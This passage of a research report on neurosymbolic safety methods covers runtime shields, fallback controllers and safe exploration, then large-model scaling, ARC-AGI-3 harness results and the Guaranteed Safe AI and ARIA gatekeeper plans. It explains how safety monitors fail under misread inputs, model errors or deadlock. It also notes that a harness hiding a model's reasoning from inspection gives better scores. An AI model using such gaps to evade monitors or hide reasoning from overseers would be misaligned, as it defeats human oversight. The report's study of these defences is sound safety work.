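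One example of a shielded system is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres if nothing flows out. The program derived this limit, which was not in the specification, from a game with 602 states in less than a second.

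A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe, so it also works with a trained network that can't be retrained. With this second kind, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, and the shield has to stay in place after training.

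Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in grid games, a simulated car, the tank and the submarine game Seaquest. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one learned faster and never crashed. The only information the car's shield needed was on which side a wall was less than 60 pixels away. In Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the score. The Seaquest agent learned from screen images, but its shield got the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, so misread predicates could not affect it.

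The guarantee also requires that the model include everything the environment can do. If the environment does something the model excludes, the game counts this as a win for the system, because a shield only has to work where its model is correct. In the tank example, all such cases lead to a "paradise state" from which the system can no longer lose. A shield built this way would then stop blocking anything, even though its model has just proved wrong. Engineers should therefore have the machine raise an alarm or stop when this happens.

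### Choosing safe subgoals in real time

In a hierarchical system, the check can also apply to the subgoals instead of individual motor commands. Potteiger and colleagues do this for a simulated quadcopter. A symbolic planner produces a route of waypoints, and a neural controller, trained in an empty space of 6 by 6 metres, flies towards whatever subgoal it receives. Ten times a second, the program does the following:

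1. It places five possible subgoals along the line between the last waypoint and the next.
2. Starting with the one closest to the next waypoint, it calculates which states the quadcopter could reach within the next second if it flew towards that subgoal.
3. If none of these states overlaps the predicted position of an obstacle, it passes the subgoal to the controller. Otherwise it tries the next candidate.
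4. If all five fail, the simulation stops and the system needs outside help.

The program represents the reachable states as a sequence of boxes. It has 20 milliseconds for each candidate, and if time remains, it repeats the calculation with smaller time steps, which makes the boxes tighter. With this *anytime* design, an answer is always ready at the deadline.

Potteiger and colleagues ran 1,000 flights per method in a simulated neighbourhood of 100 by 100 metres, and another 1,000 through a narrow corridor. The calculations ran on an embedded computer small enough for a drone to carry. A flight counted as a failure if the quadcopter collided, ran out of time or found no safe subgoal.

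| Share of flights that failed | Neighbourhood, fixed obstacles | Neighbourhood, moving obstacles | Corridor, fixed obstacles | Corridor, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly straight to the next waypoint | 33.8% | 57.0% | 26.4% | 99.9% |
| Earlier monitor with a learned safety function | 0.4% | 16.3% | 82.0% | 81.9% |
| Reachability with a constant command | 0.1% | 14.9% | 53.9% | 98.8% |
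| Reachability with the network's own commands | 0.0% | 6.6% | 11.8% | 18.3% |

The full method succeeded in 93.4% of the neighbourhood flights with moving obstacles and failed in the other 6.6%. The paper doesn't report collisions separately, so the collision rate in those flights was at most 6.6%. With fixed obstacles in the neighbourhood, none of the thousand flights failed, so there were no collisions. This result puts the failure rate on similar routes below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

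The method also chose subgoals quickly, taking about 8 to 11 milliseconds on average in the neighbourhood, where it never missed the 100-millisecond deadline. In the corridor it took 24 to 40 milliseconds and missed fewer than one deadline in a thousand. With fixed obstacles, the quadcopter reached its goal in 18 seconds on average, compared with 31 seconds for the earlier monitor.

These are good results for a network in surroundings it had not trained in, but they don't prove safety. To save time, the program computes the network's command only at the centre of each box. The command may differ elsewhere in the box, so the real quadcopter could leave the calculated region. The check also covers only one second in the neighbourhood and two in the corridor. In the braking example, a check that covered only one step would allow the vehicle to speed up at distance 5, because the crash comes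 a step later. Potteiger and colleagues chose the times to leave room for correction, but nothing guarantees that a safe subgoal will exist at the end.

### Safe exploration during training

An agent that learns by trial and error makes most of its mistakes early, so training on a real machine needs protection from the first step. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, introduced REVEL for this purpose. It combines a neural policy *f* with a simple symbolic controller *g*, for which a verifier has found an inductive invariant φ, a safe region that *g* never leaves. At each step, the combined policy is

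if *P*<sup>#</sup>(*s*, *f*(*s*)) ⊆ φ, then *f*(*s*), else *g*(*s*)

where *P*<sup>#</sup> gives every next state possible in a worst-case model. The network acts if its action is certain to stay in the region, and otherwise the symbolic controller does. Nobody has to verify the network, which matters because the verifiers available at the time could not handle a single network from these experiments within half an hour.

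The safe region may be much smaller than necessary. Suppose the first controller for the braking vehicle comes with a proof only for speeds of 0 and 1. The network may then never go faster, even with a hundred free cells ahead. REVEL therefore updates the controller as well as the network, in a loop:

1. It trains a network to imitate the current symbolic controller.
2. It improves the network by reinforcement learning, with the controller and its safe region as protection.
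3. It searches for a new symbolic controller that imitates the improved policy and that the verifier can prove safe.

The symbolic controllers are piecewise linear. They divide the states into regions and apply a linear formula in each, so a verifier can check them quickly enough to run inside the training loop.

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten control tasks. Two ordinary learning methods, one designed for safe exploration, each violated the safety requirements in eight of them. In a cruise-control task, both methods crashed into the car ahead. A version of REVEL with a fixed shield avoided the crash but braked early, while the full version closed the gap faster and braked later. Updating the shield improved performance on four tasks, substantially on two of them.

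Finding new shields takes a lot of computing time. In eight of the tasks, it took up an average of 87% of REVEL's training time, and in the slowest it took almost eight hours. The researchers also had to build the worst-case model for each task by hand, and the model doesn't change during training.

### Rules built into the output layer

A simpler method is to correct the network's outputs before anything else uses them. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) provides a software layer that does this. Engineers write the requirements as logical clauses or linear inequalities, and the layer changes any output that violates them. The layer rules out violations for every possible input, whereas penalties during training only make them rarer. Engineers can include the layer in training or add it to a finished network.

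In one example, a network reports whether a picture contains a traffic light and whether the light is red, yellow or green. Four clauses require every traffic light to have exactly one colour. On a collection of driving videos with 243 such requirements, training with the layer's corrections also made the network slightly more accurate, raising average precision from 0.288 to 0.303.

However, the outputs only have to be consistent with each other, as in the driving proofs by Manginas and colleagues, so "traffic light, green" passes even when the light is red. The layer also has no model of what happens next, so to prevent the crash in the braking example, an engineer has to do the planning beforehand and write the result as a rule: "at speed 2, do not speed up unless the distance is at least 7". A network that outputs the speed, the distance and the action could always obey this rule, but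 only for the distance it reports, which may be wrong.

### When the shield receives wrong information

The same problem affects every shield that depends on a concept extractor, whose errors may come from noise or a wrong grounding. Suppose the vehicle is 5 cells from the obstacle at speed 2, but the sensor reads 7. The shield allows the vehicle to speed up because the predicted result, speed 3 at distance 4, is safe. The vehicle actually ends up at distance 2 and can no longer avoid the crash. If the sensor had read 6, the shield would still have blocked the action.

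One remedy is to replace the single reading with a set of possible states. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses *conformal prediction*, which calibrates the size of the set on pictures with known states. An engineer might require the set to contain the true state 95% of the time. The shield then allows an action only if it is safe for every state in the set. If the possible distances are 5, 6 and 7, the shield blocks speeding up, because it would be unsafe at 5 and 6.

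Scarbro and colleagues tested this on an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera. The aircraft was less likely to reach an unsafe state than with a shield that assumes perfect perception. But at 95% confidence, one set in twenty can still miss the true state, and the calibration pictures must resemble those the aircraft receives in use.

Small risks per step also add up. Scarbro and colleagues prove that, with perfect perception, a shield that allows only actions with a risk of at most λ limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state within *n* steps to at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. This holds if the system starts safely and always has an allowed action. With λ = 0.001, the limit is about 9.5% for 100 steps.

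*Probabilistic logic shields*, introduced in 2023, use the uncertainty directly. A logic program combines the probabilities of the predicates into a probability that each action is safe. The shield multiplies the policy's preference for each action by this number and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

| Action | Policy's probability | Probability of being safe | Product | After the shield |
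|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 9.6% |
| Keep speed | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 51.9% |
| Brake | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 38.5% |

The policy still speeds up about one time in ten, although doing so is probably unsafe. Such a shield reduces risk, but it rules out an action completely only if the action has zero probability of being safe.

These shields usually check just the next step. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, extend them to whole skills. The safety of a skill is the product of the safety probabilities of its steps, averaged over the ways it might unfold. The program learns this value from experience, much as an agent learns the value of a skill, so it doesn't need a model of how the world changes. After each step, it moves its estimate towards

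P(step is safe) × [β + (1 − β) × estimated safety of the rest]

where β is the probability that the skill ends there.

In the tests, an agent crossed a simulated town using four skills, each of which took it to the next intersection in one direction. During school hours, pedestrians blocked the shortest route. On the larger map, the shielded agent committed 87% fewer violations than the same learner without a shield, and 83% fewer than one that treated safety as a constraint during training. When the safety estimates came from a separate phase before training, there were almost no violations. But Ascari and colleagues assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, so although the results show the benefit of looking further ahead, they don't show whether the method works when predicates are misread.

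### When the shield's model comes from data

The model of how the machine moves can be wrong too. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives strict guarantees during training and use, but only if the safety-relevant dynamics are known. Estimating them from data introduces errors. Suppose the brakes failed in 3 of 300 trials and the shield allows a failure rate of up to 1.5%. The estimated rate of 1% is within that limit, but a true rate of 2.6% is also compatible with the data at 95% confidence.

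*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a shield using the whole range of plausible probabilities and assumes that an adversary picks the worst. The resulting shield is safe on the real system with high confidence. It is more restrictive when data are scarce and gradually allows more actions as new data narrow the range, which is the right direction for safety.

The range describes the machine at the time the data was collected, so the shield has to detect any later change in the load or road surface. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) estimates such hidden properties during operation and filters actions according to how uncertain its predictions are. The method consistently reduced violations in tests outside the training conditions, but these tests were only in simulation.

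### What caution costs

A shield designed for the worst case also blocks some actions that would have been safe. It keeps the valve closed when the water tank holds 94 litres, although opening it would often not cause an overflow because some water normally flows out. In the braking example, if the distance sensor can be wrong by two cells, the shield lets a vehicle at speed 2 accelerate only when the reading is at least 9, rather than at least 7.

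The amount of reward lost to shielding varies a great deal. Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in all the experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, but their performance depended on how the shielding was set up. In one grid game, most versions of the shielded agent settled on a detour. The only version that found the best route could submit three actions in order of preference, from which the shield took the first safe one, and it received no penalty for corrected actions.

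An overly cautious monitor can also be dangerous. The earlier monitor in Potteiger and colleagues' comparison draws a wide circle around everything the quadcopter might reach. In the corridor, the circle rarely fitted between the obstacles, so the quadcopter hovered until time ran out or drifted into an obstacle at low speed.

In the worst case, the shield allows no action at all. This deadlock cannot occur with the fixed-point method as long as the model and the readings are correct, because every state in *W* has at least one action that stays in *W*. It can occur when readings are uncertain. Suppose the vehicle has speed 3 and its distance could be anything from 3 to 7. At distance 3 a crash is unavoidable, so no action is safe for every possible distance. The shield therefore blocks every action, even though the vehicle could still brake in time at distances from 4 to 7.

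Some earlier shields avoided deadlock, where every action is blocked, by comparing each action with the safest one available, so that at least one was always allowed. Scarbro and colleagues object that even the safest action may be very dangerous, and they use a fixed limit instead. They suggest measuring before deployment how often deadlock occurs, and treating each deadlock as an early warning that the system should not continue on its own.

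### Fallback controllers

A machine must still act when it has no allowed actions left. The usual solution is a *fallback controller*, a simple program that engineers can check thoroughly. It takes over when the main controller's action fails the safety check. REVEL's symbolic controller has this role. For the braking vehicle, the fallback would be to brake as hard as possible, which is also the best choice in the deadlock just described.

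A fallback can make the safety check easier. The program can simulate what would happen if the machine carried out the proposed action and then switched to the fallback, instead of calculating *W* in advance. From distance 5, speeding up and then braking hard ends in a crash, so the program rejects speeding up. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) does this with a learned model that also estimates its own uncertainty. It calculates a region of likely states for each future step. All the regions have to be safe, and the last has to lie inside an invariant. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate.

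The fallback controller must be able to bring the machine to safety from every state in which it might take over. A vehicle can usually stop, but a quadcopter cannot safely switch off its motors in flight. Potteiger and colleagues note that building a verified safe controller, and deciding when to switch to it, become harder as the machine's movements become more complex. They therefore select safe subgoals instead, but their system still needs outside help when no subgoal passes the safety check.

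If the fallback is a person, it has to start earlier than an automatic one. Suppose a driver needs two steps to react while the vehicle continues at speed 3. The vehicle covers six cells before braking begins and three more while braking, so the warning has to come at a distance of at least 10 cells, whereas an automatic brake could engage as late as 4.

The switch also needs information from a source that does not share the main controller's faults. If the sensor reads 7 instead of 5, a fallback that uses the same sensor takes over too late, however well engineers have verified it. A separate distance sensor that triggers the brakes directly would prevent this crash, even if it detected only that an obstacle was there.

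## Can the approach compete with large neural models and scale beyond narrow tasks?

Before a neurosymbolic system can run safely, people have to choose predicates, label pictures, check rules and, for a shield like REVEL's, build a worst-case model of each new task. Large neural models need much less of this work, and they tend to improve when developers train them with more data and computing power. If they end up doing the same jobs better, people may not choose a neurosymbolic system just because its plans are readable.

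### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. He objects to building in human knowledge of a particular domain. Twenty years earlier he had helped introduce the options framework for hierarchical reinforcement learning, so his objection does not extend to hierarchies in general.

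His explanation is largely economic. The price of computation falls exponentially, but most researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed. With a fixed amount, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results. But if the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years, while a hand-written rule about doors is no more useful than before.

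Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson" counts against hand-written predicates and rules, but much less against a planner that searches over learned states. He names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation, and a symbolic planner is a search program.

Supporters of symbolic and hierarchical structure argue that it reduces the data needed for training, transfers to new tasks and keeps small errors from accumulating over long tasks. The argument about data is strongest in robotics, because the price of computation falls much faster than the cost of having a person demonstrate a task or a robot arm attempt it ten thousand times. A simulator can generate training data cheaply, but only for situations it reproduces accurately.

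### A direct comparison on the Tower of Hanoi

In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) tested these answers at Tufts University by having a simulated robot arm play the Tower of Hanoi with coloured blocks. The player of this puzzle must move a stack from one of three places to another, one piece at a time, without ever putting a larger piece on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* pieces, so three pieces take 7 moves and four take 15.

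The neural competitor was π0, an open-weight vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. Duggan and colleagues fine-tuned two copies on 300 episodes, half of them complete games. One copy received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi", while the other received the correct next step each time, such as "Pick the red block".

The neurosymbolic system learned from 50 demonstrations of moving a single block, none of which showed a complete game. A program derived PDDL operators from these demonstrations. When the system runs, a detector locates the blocks, an ordinary planner plans the sequence of moves, and small neural networks carry them out.

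The rows marked "predicted", which are not from the paper, give the success rate expected if every move failed independently at the single-move failure rate.

| | Neurosymbolic | π0, one command | π0, given each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks, predicted | 93% | 38% | 3% |
| Three blocks, measured | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks, predicted | 86% | 12% | 0% |
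| Four blocks, measured | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Training time | 34 min | 40 h 26 min | 39 h 42 min |
| Training energy | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 0.83 kJ | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ |

Marcus presents the study in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* as evidence that a hybrid with a symbolic planner generalises far better. The four-block result supports him. Neither system had trained with four blocks, and π0 appeared to repeat its three-block routine, putting the first block on the right-hand platform instead of the middle one.

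The three-block result is less informative about planning, because the single-move rates would by themselves produce about the same gap between 95% and 34%. Duggan and colleagues attribute most of the failures to inaccurate movements, not to wrong sequences. The match between the expected and observed gaps may be partly luck, though, because the failures were not independent. Many attempts ended within the first four of fourteen subtasks, and those that got further usually finished.

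The second copy of π0 never completed a game, even though it received optimal plans. This surprised the researchers, because π0's developers had found that breaking tasks into steps helped. The researchers suggest that the varied commands made the movements less precise, while the other copy partly memorised one long routine.

### Did the task favour symbols?

The Tower of Hanoi largely favors the neurosymbolic approach because it has only a handful of objects, all visible, and its rules fit into a few lines of PDDL. A planner can solve it almost instantly, but few jobs in a kitchen or hospital are this simple.

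The neurosymbolic system also had help that isn't reflected in the comparison of 50 and 300 demonstrations. People labelled the transitions in its demonstrations, and its training data recorded which stacking moves can follow which, so it didn't have to work out the structure of the game from images alone. Its skills used block positions relative to the gripper, estimated by a detector trained for these blocks, whereas π0 worked from camera images. That difference alone could explain much of the performance gap on single moves.

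The choice of puzzle also favoured the neurosymbolic architecture. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) had introduced the architecture and shown that it solved the Tower of Hanoi, while the baselines failed even with 500 demonstrations. Several of the same researchers then ran the Tufts study. In the architecture's favour, the earlier paper also reports high success rates in kitchen tasks, nut assembly and pallet handling with a forklift, sometimes with only five demonstrations.

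Two smaller issues cast some doubt on the numbers. Duggan and colleagues report averaging over 50 episodes, but 95% of 50 is not a whole number, so the exact number of attempts is unclear. They also trained π0 with a default setting meant for a different kind of action data, but report that switching it off did not change the overall pattern.

The energy difference is probably real, because the neurosymbolic system runs without a graphics processor. For a factory with one fixed task, a tenfold energy saving per attempt may matter. The training figures for π0 cover only its adaptation to this game. Including its original training would widen the gap for a single task, but that energy can be spread over every task π0 is used for. Getting the neurosymbolic system to fold towels would presumably require a new detector, demonstrations and labels.

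*NS-VLA* tests the value of symbolic structure more fairly, by adding it to a network and comparing the hybrid with the same network alone. On LIBERO, a standard collection of simulated manipulation tasks, the hybrid succeeded in 76.5% of cases and the network alone in 71.2%. On a harder variant that the hybrid had not trained on, the success rates were 51.8% and 45.4%, and on a real robot they were 60% and 40%. The hybrid's advantage was therefore about five to six percentage points in simulation and 20 on the real robot.

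### Search without named symbols

A physical robot has since solved the four-disk puzzle without any predicates. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Vector-Quantized World Model*, describe a system that prepares for planning as follows:

1. A pretrained network turns each recorded camera image into a list of numbers, which serves as the state.
2. A controller learns to move the arm from one state to another that is not far away.
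3. A learned model of the world predicts how many calls to the controller each such trip would take.
4. A program selects a limited set of recorded states so that, from every recorded state, the controller should be able to reach one of them within a set number of calls.
5. A second network learns which selected states can follow which.

To solve a puzzle, a search program finds the shortest chain of selected states from the start to the goal, and the controller tries to reach each in turn. The selection follows the same reasoning Konidaris and colleagues used to derive symbols from skills, because a state is useful to the planner only if a skill can reach it. In a simulated version, the best success rate fell from about 90% to 40% when Xu and colleagues replaced the predicted number of calls with ordinary distance between the lists of numbers.

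On the real robot, the system learned from short stretches of play and then completed 100% of the full puzzle. π0.5, a later model than the one in the Tufts study, trained on stretches of at most five moves and completed 3%. Cosmos Policy, which builds on a video model, completed 5%. When Xu and colleagues trained both models on complete solutions of the same test cases, π0.5 reached 23% and Cosmos Policy reached 76%. The real-robot test used only this puzzle, with 18 attempts per method, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

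These results suggest that much of the advantage on the Tower of Hanoi comes from searching over a limited number of reachable states, whether or not the states have names. This weakens the case that commercial pressure alone will produce readable systems. It is also consistent with Sutton's view, since the search is general and the states are learned.

An inspector could learn much less from this system than from PDDL operators. The selected states come from recordings, so a person could presumably follow the plan by looking through the pictures. But the system contains no rule against putting a large disk on a small one. It avoids such moves because its training moves came from a symbolic planner that chose only legal ones, and because its search excludes transitions absent from the data. To forbid a move that is currently legal, an engineer would have to identify every selected state or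 transition that involves it. In simulation, the system worked well with anywhere from about 250 to 2,000 selected states.

### Language models as planners and as translators

Duggan and colleagues also asked three vision-language models to plan a solution to the puzzle from two pictures and a description of the rules. GPT-5 gave an optimal plan in 84% of 50 cases and an invalid one in 16%, taking about a minute per plan. Two much smaller models, Qwen (7 billion parameters) and PaliGemma (3 billion), produced no valid plans. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the 16% failure rate reflects what was available in 2025 rather than now.

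An invalid plan does little harm if a program catches it before anyone acts on it. Once the rules are in symbolic form, the program can check each move and request a new plan if one is illegal. If GPT-5's mistakes were independent, the chance of three invalid plans in a row would be about 0.4%, but retrying won't help if it misreads the picture the same way every time. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed this kind of division in 2024, with language models suggesting plans and external programs checking them.

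A language model can also just describe the problem and leave the planning to a planner. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, a small model used this way was more reliable than a much larger one that had to interpret the images, track the state, plan and control the agent. More capacity or more room to reason did not make up for the lack of a list of possible actions. However, the test partly measured familiarity, because its control interfaces were new to the competing models.

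The planner can still only solve the problem it receives. If the model's description omits a cup's lid, the plan will pour water onto the lid, but an engineer can at least read the description and notice what is missing.

In both experiments, people supplied the rules. The harder question for scaling is whether a system can work out the rules of an unfamiliar domain by itself.

### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

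ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out by trial and error what each action does and what the goal is. People can solve all the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published results for OpenAI's newest model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The scores depend heavily on the *harness*, the program that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness carries over only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses long conversations. The table gives the score and the run's cost, to the nearest thousand dollars, for four of the six reasoning-effort settings.

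| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

Memory seems to matter more here than effort, since Astra does better with preserved reasoning and no extra effort than with maximum effort and only its notes. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same kind of change tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol mixes the two harnesses. On the Standard harness alone, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

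Astra also learned quickly. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. For games of this kind, defenders of structure can no longer argue, as they often have, that neural systems need far more experience than people do.

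Astra's method gives defenders of neurosymbolic learning some support. It recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation it invented for the game, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze, added others for combat and moving guards, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened. Researchers have built systems that write world models as programs, but Astra is a general model, and nobody had given it predicates for these games.

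This weakens the case for hand-written symbols, but not for symbols in general. It also leaves a problem for inspection. On the Standard harness, the notes are the model's only memory between requests, so a reader can examine everything it carried over. But the near-perfect scores come from the harness that hides part of that memory, which gives developers who care mainly about performance a reason to choose it.

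ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, and notes that the games are deterministic, with fixed rules and goals. A robot could not safely learn the rules of a workshop by trial and error in the same way.

### Guaranteed safe AI

If general models can write their own world models, people could ask them to write models for others to check. The most ambitious plan of this kind is by Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, who want powerful AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee. They require three components:

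- The *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* shows that the system satisfies the specification in the world model. Its result may be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

These are the components of any formal verification, applied to far larger problems than a paddle game or a taxiing aircraft. The usual argument for proof over testing is stronger for a very capable system, which may do things its testers never thought of. Specifications about harm also need a world model, because a ban on causing injuries can't be checked without a model of how the system's outputs lead to injuries.

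Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one, and the plan relies on this. In the corridor example, where each step covers half the remaining distance to the wall, the proof amounts to noticing that the distance halves, which a few lines of code can then check. AI systems could search for proofs about complicated systems, and a small, well-tested program could check them, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found them.

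For Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model need only cover the effects that matter to the specification and, where possible, should err on the side of caution. Suppose a robot arm needs half a second to stop, and the model assumes a person can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The arm then has to start braking while the person is still at least 1 metre away, plus whatever distance the arm itself covers. The guarantee holds without predicting what the person will do, as long as nobody moves faster than the model assumes.

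### Objections about the physical world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that formal verification won't work for the dangers that matter most. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the initial conditions, which would be very difficult to collect. He adds that engineers have understood these limits for decades, and he finds it puzzling that leading advocates have mostly dismissed them.

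*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses biology as an example. Predicting how biological material affects the body would require quantum chemistry and, in the speaker's words, "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Researchers do not yet know what a large share of human genetic material does.

Dalrymple and colleagues' allowance for incomplete models is a good reply for the robot arm, where a speed limit is enough, but a poor one for a newly designed molecule, because nobody knows a comparable limit on its effects in the body. A cautious model would have to treat almost every new molecule as possibly lethal, so the verifier would reject nearly all of them, including useful medicines. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how many important dangers have a limit that is both safe and loose enough to allow useful work.

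Supporters also reply that formal methods have remained rare because they needed scarce experts, and that AI systems able to write specifications and proofs will remove that need. Recent progress makes this plausible, but it addresses only part of the objection, because better provers cannot supply missing measurements. AI might eventually help with those too, by designing instruments and experiments, but this would take far longer than writing a proof.

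There is more agreement about software, where people wrote the rules themselves. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk welcomes verified software, but says it cannot replace other AI safety work and thinks a plan to build it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

### What became of the UK programme

The main attempt to put the proposal into practice is the £59 million programme described in *Safeguarded AI*, from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA started the programme in 2024 with Dalrymple as director, and it is due to end in late 2027. The original aim was to show that AI could control systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it proposes.

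In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a funding round for specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explains in the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general models would soon develop many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he would probably have selected no team. His reasoning is very close to Sutton's lesson, although the programme was devoted to explicit models.

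The new director, Nora Ammann, set out the revised plan in May 2026. She reports in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools for formal modelling and proof. She now thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely, so the programme aims to make society more resilient instead. ARIA also dropped a planned second call for physical applications, but the first projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. Eight new projects with £22 million in funding will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure.

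ARIA attributes this change to the speed of AI progress, which it says has disproved its earlier assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The change should therefore not be read as an admission that Dickson was right. Ammann still lists medical devices and robots around people as possible later applications, but the programme now concentrates on the area where Dickson's objections are weakest. There is also a precedent in an earlier DARPA programme, where verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The difficulty then was the human effort required, which grew too quickly with the size of the system.

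For physical machines, Ammann describes a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller, all certified together, much like a shield with a fallback. She expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to audit these especially carefully. Siu and colleagues' participants audited specifications poorly, usually approving ones that allowed their team to lose. Part of the programme's money therefore goes to tools that show reviewers counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Ammann also leaves open how reliable the AI systems that write the formal models will be, and a proof checker cannot make up for a hazard missing from those models.

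## What do safety-critical industries require, and what has been shown there?

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It records which hazards the designers considered and how they dealt with each one, so that an independent assessor can look for any they forgot. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to produce one.

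### What a safety case contains

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, such as "this drone can survey a site without injuring anyone". It divides that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes a case for the drone system ArduCopter, which is meant to justify confidence in its autonomous surveillance flights. The case rests on these properties:

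- *Intent*: the specification describes what people actually want.
- *Correctness*: the system does what the specification describes, in the conditions where it will operate.
- *Innocuity*: anything the system does beyond the specification causes no unacceptable harm.

One of the narrower, lower-level claims relies on static analysis, which examines program code without running it. The case states separately why static analysis can support that type of claim, so an assessor can challenge the reasoning as well as the result.

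Suppose a neurosymbolic drone needs a safety case for choosing landing sites, and its rule allows a landing only if `flat`, `clear` and `no_people` are all true.

| Part of the case | Evidence from the symbolic level | Evidence still needed for the neural parts |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | Explicit limits, such as "daylight only" | Labelled images from all permitted conditions |
| Hazards | A list of predicates, which an assessor can search for gaps | Trials that look for hazards without a predicate |
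| Requirements | A rule for each requirement | An error limit for each predicate in the rule |
| Correctness | A proof that no plan breaks the rules | Measured error rates, including in glare, rain and sensor noise |
| Innocuity | A complete list of rules, from which engineers can delete unnecessary ones | Tests, bounds on outputs, or a shield |
| Records | A log of predicates, rules and plans | The images and motor commands from the same moments |
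| Changes | A new proof when a rule changes | New tests when a network changes |

The symbolic level helps most with requirements. Engineers can trace "Never land near a person" to the landing rule, then to `no_people`, and then to the concept extractor. The rule also shows which of the extractor's errors are dangerous. The drone may land on someone if the extractor wrongly reports `no_people`, whereas it only has to look for another site if the extractor reports a person who isn't there. Engineers can therefore set a strict limit for the first error and a looser one for the second, though a drone that rejects every site will eventually run out of battery. A network that maps images directly to motor commands has no such intermediate value on which to set a limit.

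Data coverage still takes as much work as before. Suppose the drone may encounter six kinds of ground, four levels of light and five kinds of weather, which makes 120 combinations. By the same arithmetic as for skill trials, showing with 95% confidence that the extractor misses fewer than 1% of people takes about 300 pictures of people without a miss. Doing this for every combination takes about 36,000 pictures, and some combinations, such as snow at dusk, may occur on only a few days a year. The engineers then have to do something similar for `flat` and `clear`.

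Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a neural network, because nobody can list everything the network responds to. Developers instead have to show that the consequences of unexpected responses are limited, for example by adding a shield that can block a landing regardless of what the network proposes.

### What the current rules require

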